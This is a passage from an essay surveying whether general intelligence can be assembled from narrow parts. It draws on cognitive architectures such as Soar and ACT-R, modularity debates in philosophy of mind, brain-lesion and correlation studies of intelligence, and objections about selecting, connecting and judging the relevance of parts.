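In Goertzel's example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to work out whether he is helpful. It can use logical inference, or it can switch to evolutionary learning, which repeatedly varies candidate answers and keeps the better ones. If translating the problem for evolutionary learning takes 2 units of computation, the step itself takes 5, and translating the result back takes 2, then switching takes 9 units and is worthwhile if inference alone would take 60. Goertzel also conjectures that processes work best together when they are neither too similar nor too different, because nearly identical processes get stuck at the same points and very different ones can't use each other's partial results.

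Goertzel hopes these conjectures will lead to theorems, and the paper doesn't test them by experiment. But the inequality shows why separate skills are hard to combine. If 1,000 processes each needed a separate translator for every other process, the system would need 999,000 translators. If they all read and wrote one shared format, 2,000 would be enough. The Common Model has such a format in its working memory, and Goertzel's system, OpenCog, has one large shared memory. Minsky's society has no common language, so it depends on each process needing to deal with only a few others.

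The designs are hard to compare more exactly. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) observes that no formal framework for doing so exists yet and begins to develop one.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

The accounts so far are about parts that work side by side. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also divides the mind into levels, each of which uses the one below:

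1. **Code**, or neurons in a brain.
2. **Sensory modalities**, such as sight and hearing.
3. **Concepts**, which the mind abstracts from experience and stores for reuse.
4. **Thoughts**, which arrange concepts into structures that the mind uses once, as a sentence arranges words.
5. **Deliberation**, which is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts or plans.

Yudkowsky illustrates this by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb. "Triangular" and "light bulb" are concepts, and together they form a thought. The visual system produces the picture. Yudkowsky pictured a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and suggests that the edges became round because sharp glass is dangerous. Deliberation would begin if someone then designed a lamp for the bulb.

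Leaving out a level can make a problem look impossibly large. A computer chip adds any two 32-bit numbers by working on their individual digits. A programmer who didn't know about digits might try to store every sum, which would take about 18 billion billion entries. Yudkowsky thinks that much early AI research made this mistake with common sense, by storing conclusions that people work out from mental images as needed. A large collection of task skills could have the same fault if its builders included the results of general thinking but left out the processes that produce them.

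The paper presents a design, not a working system. Yudkowsky also warns that copying the five levels would not be enough, because an AI would need the right parts on each. But the theory shows how someone can believe that intelligence has many parts and still doubt that those parts are skills. Yudkowsky compares them to the heart, which keeps a person alive by supplying the rest of the body with oxygen and is not an organ for running down prey.

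### Faculties and task skills

Like the heart, most parts of the Common Model serve many tasks. They are faculties rather than skills at particular tasks. In one of Laird's examples, an instructor asks a Soar agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person named by the resulting word. The agent uses its rules to interpret the instruction and its visual system to rotate the word, which becomes "MOM". It then retrieves the identity of its mother's sister from its memory for facts and their last meeting from its memory for experiences. The agent doesn't need a separate skill for this kind of question, and the same faculties could help it with other tasks, such as finding a lost key.

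Declarative memory could not do any task alone, but it is not a narrow ability, because almost any task can use it. The architectures therefore support the claim that a mind can consist of parts that are not minds. This claim is weaker than the composition hypothesis, which says that the parts can be narrow.

However, these systems do contain narrow parts, namely their rules. A rule for lowering an aircraft's landing gear is no use in a kitchen. We could see a Soar agent as thousands of narrow rules, with the memories and decision cycle only joining them together. On this view, Soar is a fairly direct test of the hypothesis, and the result depends on how general its agents have become.

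The line between faculties and skills is also less sharp in practice than in the Common Model. Laird's comparison of the two architectures notes that many ACT-R agents include modules for a specific task. For instance, an agent that processes language may have extra storage for half-finished sentences. Builders add these modules when the general parts are too limited, which suggests that a few faculties are not always enough.

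### What the architectures have achieved and where they stalled

The largest Soar agent that Laird lists is TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot from the 1990s with more than 8,000 rules. With a companion system for helicopters, it could fly every kind of US tactical air mission in simulation. It could change its mission in flight and talk to other pilots in standard military language. This is good evidence that a fixed procedure can coordinate thousands of rules in real time. But TacAir-Soar was an expert only in flying, because its rules were about flying.

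Rosie, an agent that Laird's group has developed since 2011, is much broader. It learns tasks from a person who explains them in a restricted form of English, and it can often generalise from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including Sudoku and tic-tac-toe. For each one, it learned the goal, the legal moves and what counts as failure. It has also learned to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building. The rules for each new game are narrow, but Rosie's breadth also depends on the considerable knowledge it starts with about language and how to learn from a teacher.

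Laird has rated Soar on 15 capabilities that a human-like agent should have, many from a list by Newell. Soar fully had 8, such as working in real time and reasoning about the past and future. It partly had 5, including language and learning from experience. It lacked a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. Laird doubts these ratings because Soar may have a capability in a few tasks but not across the range a general agent would face. After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

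Laird thinks Soar most lacks the ability to start with its architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable at a wide range of tasks. Rosie makes little progress unless a person guides it closely. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items and still worked in real time, so the difficulty is getting the right items into them rather than storing them. People write most of the rules by hand, which is slow and takes expertise. Chunking can't replace this work because it only turns reasoning the agent has already done into faster rules. It adds new information only if the reasoning drew on some, such as a teacher's answer.

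This is a serious problem for the composition hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it. Soar's builders found a simple procedure that joins narrow rules well, but they didn't find one that supplies the rules an unfamiliar task needs. Laird leaves open whether the agents only lack knowledge or whether the architecture can't represent and learn the kinds they need. A large enough supply of rules might produce general intelligence in the first case, but more rules would not be enough in the second.

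### Adding knowledge of the system's own thinking

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) addresses one possible fault. It proposes adding metacognition, which is reasoning about one's own thinking. Some architectures have a separate module that supervises the rest, but Laird and colleagues think the ordinary cycle can do this if working memory contains the right information, and they propose three additions.

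First, each module would report its own state, for example that a memory search has failed or that an answer is uncertain. Second, the system would keep a record of past situations so that it could review its own reasoning. Third, it would represent imaginary situations and mark them as imaginary, so that it could plan without mistaking the plan for reality. Soar already has versions of all three, while ACT-R lacks some.

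One example is the word game Wordle, in which players guess a five-letter word. An agent might retrieve "tripe" from memory, along with reports that the word is uncommon but feels very familiar. The agent can't remember seeing it in the game, but it reasons that an uncommon word would only feel so familiar if it had been an earlier answer, so it tries another word.

In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator and closes the door after every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot reviews its memory of the task, finds that it kept closing the door just before opening it again, and learns to leave the door open while there are more items to store.

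Such reports would help the clinic program in the Lisbon example, which has trouble telling whether the clinics are full or the city's name is misspelt. If the program reported low confidence in its reading of the name, the rest of the system would have a reason to check it. But the system would still have to be given, or learn, the knowledge of what to do with the report. Laird and colleagues don't specify that knowledge in detail, and they illustrate the proposal with examples instead of testing it.

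### Language models as a source of knowledge

Language models have much of the common-sense knowledge that Soar lacks, so researchers have started to combine the two. In Yuan and colleagues' system, one language model turns a problem description into Soar rules, Soar runs them, and a second model analyzes the results and suggests improvements. More than 86% of attempts produced rules that worked. The system also found useful shortcuts, so its agents solved the jug puzzle in about twice the smallest possible number of cycles.

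The test was easier than it may seem, because every problem was a version of the jug puzzle and the models could consult Soar's official examples, which include rules for that puzzle. The experiment shows that a language model can write and improve rules for a familiar type of problem, but not whether one could do so for a task that nobody has expressed in Soar.

Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, tried using language models to move knowledge between the two architectures by translating a program that counts. Across six attempts in each direction, the first drafts had syntax error rates of 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R. All the translations eventually worked, but only after experts corrected them. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer models would probably need less help. Still, even this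 simple skill was surprisingly hard to move between two architectures that have so much in common.

Other designs keep the language model as part of the running agent. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot built around a Soar agent. A language model translates between English and the agent's symbols and supplies general knowledge, while Soar keeps track of the situation, reasons about it and directs the robot. The researchers had done little to connect the model to this agent, though they had used language models as a source of knowledge in other projects.

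If such a robot turned out to be general, it would be a success for cognitive architectures but weaker evidence for the composition hypothesis. The architecture would still join the parts, but the missing knowledge would come from a language model, which is far broader than any of Soar's rules.

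## Whether human intelligence is itself assembled from parts

People are the usual proof that general intelligence is possible. If human intelligence comes entirely from narrow parts, the weak form of the composition hypothesis is true, because every person is an example. If it depends on a part that is already general, people don't support the hypothesis, although a machine might still achieve general intelligence by combining narrow parts.

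### Fodor's modules

The modern debate began with *The Modularity of Mind*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor published in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine features of a mental module in Fodor's sense:

- Domain specificity: it handles only a limited kind of input, such as faces or speech.
- Mandatory operation: it runs automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
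- Limited accessibility: the rest of the mind gets its result but not the steps that led there.
- Speed: it usually takes half a second or less.
- Informational encapsulation: it uses only its input and its own store of information, and nothing else the person knows.
- Shallow outputs: its results are fairly simple. It might identify a dog, but not a proton.
- Fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuitry in the brain.
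- Characteristic breakdown: damage can disable it while other systems keep working.
- Characteristic development: it matures at a typical pace and in a typical order.

A system is a module if it has most of these features to an appreciable degree, and informational encapsulation is the most important. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system doesn't use that person's knowledge of their lengths.

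Fodor thought that perception and language are made of such modules, which pass their results to central systems that form beliefs and make decisions. He argued that central systems can't be modules, because anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe. On this view the human mind has narrow parts around a general centre, so it is not an example of what the composition hypothesis describes.

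Critics doubt that even perception is as closed as Fodor claimed. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. In another experiment, when a sentence was missing the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange. Defenders reply that many such effects are on judgement, not perception. For instance, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, but the difference disappeared when participants in a follow-up study were told to report only how far away the target looked.

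### Carruthers's case for modules throughout

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that central thought also consists largely of modules. Fodor's definition is too strict for this claim, so in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, Carruthers starts with a looser one, in which a module is an "isolable functional sub-component", like the tape deck in a hi-fi system. Modules can share parts and contain smaller modules, and many are learning systems. In *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, Carruthers even drops the requirement that modules be encapsulated.

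One of Carruthers's arguments comes from biology. Evolution tends to produce separate organs for separate jobs, such as the heart and the liver, so he thinks we should expect separate mental mechanisms for estimating numbers, predicting collisions and working out what other people think. He argues that a general problem-solver would have been too slow to compete with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections. Brain areas don't seem able to change size independently, so evolution may not be able to adjust mental abilities one at a time. And a few general problem-solvers with a library of specialised programs might do as well as many specialised devices. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that even if a modular mind were the best design, this would not show that the mind evolved that way.

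Carruthers's other main argument is that if the mind is a kind of computer, it can't consult everything a person knows before reaching each conclusion, because that would take far too long. Each process must therefore work with limited information. The usual reply is that a process can have access to a large store of information without reading all of it, much as a person can use a library without opening every book.

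One of Carruthers's examples shows how little the looser definition requires. A module for practical reasoning takes the animal's strongest desire, say for water, and searches for a belief about how to satisfy it, such as that going to the stream would provide water. If the animal can go to the stream now, it does. Otherwise, the module searches for a way to make that possible, and if it finds none after a certain number of steps, it moves on to the next desire. This procedure is simple and separable from the rest of the mind, but it isn't narrow, because it works for any desire and can use beliefs about anything. It is more like a faculty in a cognitive architecture than a skill at one task.

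Carruthers also accepts that human reasoning is much more flexible than this module, and in *Moderately massive modularity* he describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". So even if he is right, people may not be a clear example of general intelligence built from narrow parts.

### What damage and blindness show about the parts

The best evidence for separate parts comes from people who lose one ability and keep the rest. Some people can no longer recognise faces, a condition called prosopagnosia, although their thinking is otherwise normal. Carruthers describes a man who had lost most of his grammar but could still find the fault in a complex machine and understand what other people were thinking. People with Williams syndrome can be good at language and at understanding others but have severe difficulty with spatial reasoning.

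These cases show that the brain can lose one ability without the others, but they don't show that each ability has its own dedicated tissue. A region that responds strongly to faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, once thought to be only for producing speech, also helps people recognise and sequence actions. Selective loss also doesn't show that a part is innate. Brain damage can selectively disrupt reading, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for a reading module to have evolved, so learning must have created whatever the damage destroyed.

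Studies of people blind from an early age provide further evidence that experience can change what a part of the brain does. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that the visual cortex of these people became active when they read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that this area was contributing to their reading. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses caused blind readers to make more mistakes, but the same pulses had no effect on sighted people's ability to identify raised letters by touch.

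Carruthers doesn't think such flexibility counts against evolved modules, because they need not occupy fixed pieces of tissue. That is a fair reply for language, which children everywhere learn on a similar schedule, but a weaker one for Braille, which nobody evolved to read. If people can build new specialised parts as they need them, we again have to ask whether the ability to build them is itself made of narrow parts.

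An experiment with disoriented rats shows what a mind might be like if its parts could not share information. Researchers showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, then turned them around until they lost their bearings. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They did not use a strong scent or pattern on one wall to distinguish the corners, although rats can use such cues in other situations. Children under about six make the same mistake even when one wall is brightly coloured. Adults make it too if they have to repeat speech while they search, but not if they have to repeat a rhythm. Carruthers concludes that language joins information from modules that would otherwise be isolated.

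### The multiple-demand network

Brain scans suggest another candidate for the general part. Certain regions at the front of the brain and in the parietal cortex, farther back, become active during many kinds of difficult task. Neuroscientists call them the multiple-demand network, and the psychologist John Duncan has linked them to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Duncan's theory also explains why damage to the frontal lobes often leaves a person's IQ unchanged. According to *Binet's Error*, the frontal lobes set up goals for a task, keep them active and check progress towards them. An IQ test that mostly measures existing knowledge may not detect the loss of this ability. Duncan tested the ability with a task in which pairs of letters and digits appear rapidly on a screen. The participant must read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits and switch sides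 at a signal. Some people, especially those with frontal damage, can explain these rules correctly and still not follow them.

Scans can show that a region is active during a task but not that the task depends on it, so studies of brain damage are a stronger test. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, measured how much damage 80 patients had in the multiple-demand and language networks. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted how much fluid intelligence they had lost, while damage to the language network did not. For verbal fluency, the pattern was reversed. Alexandra Woolgar says in the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Do we need language to think* (2018) that these results undermine the idea that language is at the core of sophisticated reasoning.

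This counts against Carruthers's view of language but does not refute it. Most puzzles in tests of fluid intelligence involve only shapes, so people may be able to solve them without combining information from different domains.

A larger study reached a different conclusion about which regions matter. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients who had damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and those with damage on the right did worst. The researchers concluded that fluid intelligence depends mainly on a set of right frontal regions rather than a more widely distributed network, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*.

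Either result is hard to reconcile with the theory that every part of the mind is narrow, because one restricted set of regions seems to matter for many unfamiliar problems. But these regions don't do everything. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) note that a loss of fluid intelligence predicts patients' difficulties with several classic laboratory tests, but not with a task closer to everyday life. A person might do well on Raven's puzzles and still be unable to organise a morning of errands.

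### Why scores on different tests correlate

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if one is about vocabulary and the other about rotating shapes. Charles Spearman, who reported this pattern in 1904, explained it with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test. If *g* correlates at 0.63 with each of two tests that have nothing else in common, the tests will correlate with each other at 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.4.

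Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, using artificial test scores, that the pattern of correlations attributed to a general factor can appear without one. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small processes and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they share some of these processes.

Suppose there are 100 processes, all independent, so that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws on 40 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 40 work. Any process in the first test has a 40% chance of being in the second, so the two tests share 40 × 0.4 = 16 processes on average. If all the processes vary equally from person to person, the correlation is

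r = shared processes ÷ √(processes in test 1 × processes in test 2) = 16 ÷ √(40 × 40) = 0.4

This is the same correlation as in Spearman's account. The overlap would vary by chance, but nearly all pairs of tests would share between 11 and 21 processes, giving correlations from about 0.28 to 0.53. If ten tests all correlated at 0.4 with one another, a single dimension would explain 46% of the variation in scores. That is within the 40–60% range typical for people, although the example includes no general ability. The theory also explains why more complex tests tend to correlate more strongly. Two tests that each drew on 80 of the 100 processes would share 64 and have a correlation of 0.8.

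Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary understands more of a science lesson, and the reasoning the child learns there makes it easier to work out the meanings of new words. Once growth stops, each ability has reached the level

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼ × xⱼ

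where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would have reached alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much it gains from each other ability j. Consider a child whose vocabulary and reasoning would have reached 96 and 48 alone, and suppose that each gains a fifth of the other's final level. They end up at 110 and 70, since 96 + 0.2 × 70 = 110 and 48 + 0.2 × 110 = 70. If the starting limits are independent and vary equally across many children, the final levels have a correlation of 0.38.

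In process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, each test uses some processes specific to its subject and others shared across many subjects, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. The shared processes can be bottlenecks. For example, a person who correctly sees the shapes in 90% of puzzles, but keeps track of the rules in only half, will solve about 45%. Seeing the shapes correctly in every puzzle would raise this only to 50%. Tests therefore correlate most strongly when they depend heavily on the shared processes. In this theory, *g* is only a summary of how well these several processes work together.

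So correlations between tests do not show that the mind has a single general part. But the alternative explanations don't imply that all its parts are narrow either. In the sampling example, each process contributes to 40% of all tests, and process overlap theory relies on processes that serve many subjects. Mutualism fits the composition hypothesis best because it requires no general ability, but each ability must still help others develop, which a completely narrow one would not do. Carruthers's modules could also produce the correlations, since they can share parts.

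Brain studies have not settled the question. *Fractionating Human Intelligence* links different components of intelligence to different brain networks and uses simulations to argue that *g* appears because tasks use several networks at once. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) found that in 241 patients, lower *g* was associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal cortex, including the fibres that connect distant regions. The researchers suggest that general intelligence draws on connections between regions to combine verbal, spatial and other processes. Damage to a connection could therefore lower many scores at once, even if every region it joined was specialised.

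All these correlations are also limited evidence about the composition hypothesis, because they measure differences between people, while the hypothesis is about what is inside each person. If everyone had an equally good general learner, it would contribute to every test but create no correlation between them.

### Comparing the Common Model with brain scans

The Common Model of Cognition describes a single mind as five parts that communicate mostly through working memory. In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues tested whether the brain has the same layout. They used scans of 200 people doing tasks that involved language, decisions, social judgement and other kinds of thinking. They matched each part of the model to a brain region, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex, and compared the model's connections with six rival layouts of the same five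 regions.

In three of the rivals, one region was a hub and the others could communicate only through it. In the other three, signals passed along a chain from perception to action. The researchers tested each layout with a method called dynamic causal modelling. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give its basic equation:

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions and x is what happens in the task, such as a picture appearing. C describes how those events affect the regions, and A describes how the regions affect one another. A layout determines which connections A may contain. The method adjusts the strengths of those connections until the predicted activity matches the scans as closely as possible. The Common Model did much better than all six rivals, in each kind of task and overall.

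Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison with 168 people who were resting. On the assumption that everyone's brain has the same layout, the evidence favoured the Common Model over each rival by more than 10^250 to 1. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the method multiplies the evidence from each person, so odds of only 31 to 1 per person would produce it. When they allowed different layouts to suit different people, the Common Model had a 96.4% probability of being the best of the seven.

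The main limit of these tests is the choice of alternatives. Five regions have 20 possible one-way connections between them, which allows 1,048,576 layouts, but the researchers compared only seven. The layout that performed best, the Common Model, was also fairly similar to one of the others. Sibert and colleagues describe it as roughly a hub layout with working memory at the centre and a direct link between perception and action. Three of the researchers on the 200-person study, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, had proposed the model they were testing.

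Hake, Sibert and Stocco, in *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, addressed part of this problem by deriving a layout from the data. Using the same 200 people, they looked for cases in which earlier activity in one region improved predictions of later activity in another. The resulting layout agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's effect on itself. It included direct links from perception and action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks. But the layouts differed considerably from task to task, and the researchers had to assume that all the tasks shared a single underlying layout.

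Other work suggests that the model's connections need revision. Wapstra, Ketola and colleagues (2022), in *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, scanned 111 people, 70 of whom had Parkinson's disease. A version of the model in which procedural memory controls what other regions send to working memory fitted the data better than one in which procedural memory writes to working memory directly. It is also difficult to tell whether such estimates of connectivity are stable and replicable, as *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) illustrates with data from the same project.

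The most serious limit for the composition hypothesis is that the researchers chose the five regions in advance. The method therefore could not have revealed whether working memory consists of hundreds of narrow mechanisms, or whether perception and memory are one system. The results are some evidence that the brain's large faculties communicate roughly as the Common Model proposes, but they don't show what the faculties are made of.

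### A few ideas or many stored patterns

Kilov disagrees with Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell about what people do with this machinery. Krakauer and colleagues' main example of doing more with less is the inverse square law, under which a force or signal falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. A physicist who understands the law for gravity can reuse it for electric charge, sound and light. Someone who missed the connection would have to learn four separate formulas.

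Kilov accepts that such discoveries are real but thinks that they are rare and that most expertise is a large store of specialised patterns. Chess masters remember positions from real games much better than beginners do, but most of their advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Surgeons' years of practice did not predict their performance on a surgical simulator, but earlier experience with that simulator did. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did. Kilov suggests that experts can look flexible because they have met so many variations that cases which seem new to everyone else are familiar to them.

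A 1998 chess match gives a more direct sign of what expertise consists of. Garry Kasparov had beaten his opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but when both players could use computers to calculate tactics, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Kilov takes this to mean that much of Kasparov's superiority came from pattern recognition and rapid calculation. However, this was only one short match, and Kasparov still had to choose a strategy.

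Kilov also argues that repeated scientific breakthroughs may be partly luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about 207 will get at least 15 heads without any special skill. Kilov puts the number at about ten, so the correct figure makes the point stronger. Similarly, if enough scientists look for unifying ideas, a few will find several. Luck might explain why some scientists succeed more often than others, but not how any of them recognised that the same law applied to both gravity and electric charge.

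The strongest evidence for Krakauer and colleagues' view is how quickly people can start an unfamiliar task. They cite experiments in which, after a few minutes of spoken instructions, people organised information in the way a task required, while other primates needed long trial-and-error training to do the same. A store of patterns can't easily explain this, because the person may never have done the task before. Kilov can reply that the person already knows the words and has followed many instructions. But that knowledge applies to almost any task someone can describe, so it isn't narrow.

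## Objections: selection, integration and unforeseen tasks

Neither cognitive architectures nor the human mind is a clear example of general intelligence made entirely of narrow parts. Critics of the composition hypothesis think such an intelligence is impossible. They argue that a system of narrow parts could not choose between them, connect them, judge what is relevant or handle new kinds of problems, and that good test scores would not prove otherwise.

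### Choosing the right part

The regress in the argument for composition becomes an objection if we apply it to the selector:

1. A collection of narrow abilities can solve an unfamiliar problem only if something chooses the right ones for it.
2. Choosing the right ones for unfamiliar problems takes general intelligence.
3. Therefore, any collection that solves unfamiliar problems has a selector with general intelligence, and narrow parts alone are not enough.

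The second premise is doubtful because some ways of choosing which part to use take very little intelligence. In bidding, for example, each part estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and the highest bidder gets it. No part has to understand every field, since a chess program only has to recognise chess. But the estimates must also be good outside each part's own field. A chess program given a draughts problem might bid high because the board looks like a chessboard. One reader of *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post that questions how feasible general intelligence is, thought the remaining task was to make specialised programs less certain about questions further from their own area.

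The selector can also use trial and error. Another reader of the post mentioned the weighted majority algorithm, a simple rule for combining predictions. Suppose 1,000 programs answer the same series of yes-or-no questions. Each program starts with a weight of 1, and the system gives the answer with the greater total weight. After each question, it halves the weight of every program that was wrong.

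Whenever the system makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total falls to three-quarters of its previous value or less. After M mistakes, it is at most 1,000 × (3/4)^M. If the best program has made m mistakes, its own weight is (1/2)^m, which can't be more than the total. It follows that

M ≤ (m + log₂ 1,000) ÷ log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.4 × (m + 10)

If one of the programs is never wrong, the system makes at most 24 mistakes, however long the series is. If the best program makes 10 mistakes, the system makes at most 48. To achieve this, the selector only has to add up weights and halve some of them.

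The rule works only if all the programs answer the same question, the system finds out the right answer each time, and mistakes are tolerable. The man who needs dialysis in Lisbon can't try 24 bad plans before he gets a good one. He also needs several programs to work together, which the algorithm doesn't arrange. As one reader objected, the challenge is to combine programs from different areas, such as one for social situations and one for the stock market.

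A third method is learned routing, in which developers train a small network to send each problem to the part that did best on similar ones. This avoids trial and error during use, but the network has little basis for choosing a part when a problem is unlike any in its training.

Choosing which narrow ability to use therefore doesn't require general intelligence when problems recur or mistakes do little harm. The objection is still strong for unfamiliar problems that a system must get right the first time. Looking ahead, as Soar does, helps only if the system can already predict the result of each choice.

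### Connecting the parts

Even a perfect selector would not help if the parts could not use one another's results. Peter Voss, who runs the AI company Aigo.ai, argues in *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* (Towards Data Science) that narrow systems have such different designs and data formats that combining them would typically be impossible. He also says developers can't simply add missing features such as short-term memory.

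The number of connections seems to make this worse. If every pair of parts needs its own link to exchange information, *n* parts need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 10 parts need 45 and 100 parts need 4,950. General intelligence would presumably take a great many narrow parts, so according to this objection, nobody could connect them all.

However, a shared workspace reduces the 4,950 links to 100. Similarly, Goertzel's processes share a format, so they don't need a translator for every pair.

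A workspace needs a common format, and its parts can share only what that format can express. If the format is English, a program that recognises faces could output "a man of about forty", but not most of the detail it would need to recognise him again. Parts may also have to wait. At the Common Model's rate of one action every 50 milliseconds, 100 parts with something to contribute would take five seconds to have one turn each.

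The post on the myth of general intelligence uses invented numbers to illustrate how combining two specialists could produce a system less powerful than either. It scores systems from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get a system's power. Two specialists score (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5), so each has a power of 2,500. A perfect combination would score (100, 100, 5), for a power of 50,000. But if the two are hard to connect, the combination might score only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205.

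OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measures a real loss of this kind. The test uses the same kind of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra later played well. After every move, the standard software discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

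The model was the same in both set-ups, so the improvement came from the information it could carry from one move to the next. This was one model passing information to itself, and parts with different designs would probably lose more when passing it to each other.

The quality of the links is therefore a serious obstacle, but their number is not. Language models have made good links easier to build because they can translate between formats that weren't designed to work together. However, a system that relies on a language model for this has a very broad component, so it isn't built only from narrow abilities.

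### Judging what is relevant

Sharing information is useful only if the system can tell which information matters. Suppose a woman sees that her neighbour's hydrangeas have turned from pink to blue. Hydrangeas tend to be blue in acidic soil, and acidic groundwater can dissolve lead from old pipes. Her house has a well and old pipes, so she has a reason to test her drinking water. A gardening module and a plumbing module would each have only part of the information needed to reach that conclusion.

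Fodor's argument that central thought can't consist of modules is about cases like this one:

1. Anything a person believes might be relevant to whether they should believe something else.
2. A module can use only its own limited store of information.
3. Therefore, no module can judge what a person should believe, given everything they know.

Giving one part access to everything doesn't obviously help, because that part might take too long to check it all. A person with 100,000 beliefs has about 5 billion pairs of beliefs. At a million pairs a second, checking every pair would take 83 minutes, and checking every set of three at the same rate would take more than five years. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding what matters without checking everything the frame problem. They borrowed the name from a narrower problem in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

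Carruthers replies that a process can use a simple rule to choose what to consult, such as checking the most familiar facts first and stopping as soon as one of them settles the matter. Such a rule would sometimes miss something important, but people also miss important things. Most people in Gick and Holyoak's experiment didn't notice that the fortress story could help with the tumour problem. A machine could therefore judge relevance as well as people do without being very good at it.

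Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars gave a different answer in 2005, based on global workspace theory, in which specialised processes compete to broadcast information to all the others. Each process compares the broadcast with the facts it stores and responds if it finds a connection. Since they all do this at once, 1,000 processes with 100 facts each would finish in the time 100 comparisons take, rather than 100,000. Once acidic soil is broadcast, the process that stores facts about pipes can respond, even though nothing in the system had predicted that pipes would be relevant.

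This is a good reply to the claim that narrow parts can't find relevant facts, but it doesn't explain how the system chooses between their responses. If forty specialists respond, something has to rank what they return, which is the selector's problem again. Fodor also argued that some considerations depend on a person's beliefs as a whole. For example, a scientist may prefer a theory because it makes everything else she accepts fit together more simply. No specialist could measure that from its own store. Everyday decisions seldom depend on this kind of judgement, so the objection is most serious for a system meant to do original science.

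### Problems that no existing skill fits

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives the example of a chequerboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The question is whether 31 dominoes can cover it if each domino covers two neighbouring squares. A program could try one arrangement after another, but counting colours is much quicker. Every domino covers one black and one red square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. Someone skilled only at arranging dominoes might never think of counting colours.

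The objection is that a fixed stock of skills can solve only problems that some skill or combination of them fits. Unfamiliar environments will keep producing problems that no skill or combination fits, and a generally intelligent system must solve many of these. If so, no fixed stock is enough.

A defender of the composition hypothesis can accept this and let the stock of abilities grow, as DragonGod's ensemble does. One reader of the post on the myth of general intelligence suggested that the part that produces new skills need not be generally intelligent by itself. But the post had already noted that writing good programs for any problem might require a general understanding of problems.

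#### Is generality a yes-or-no property?

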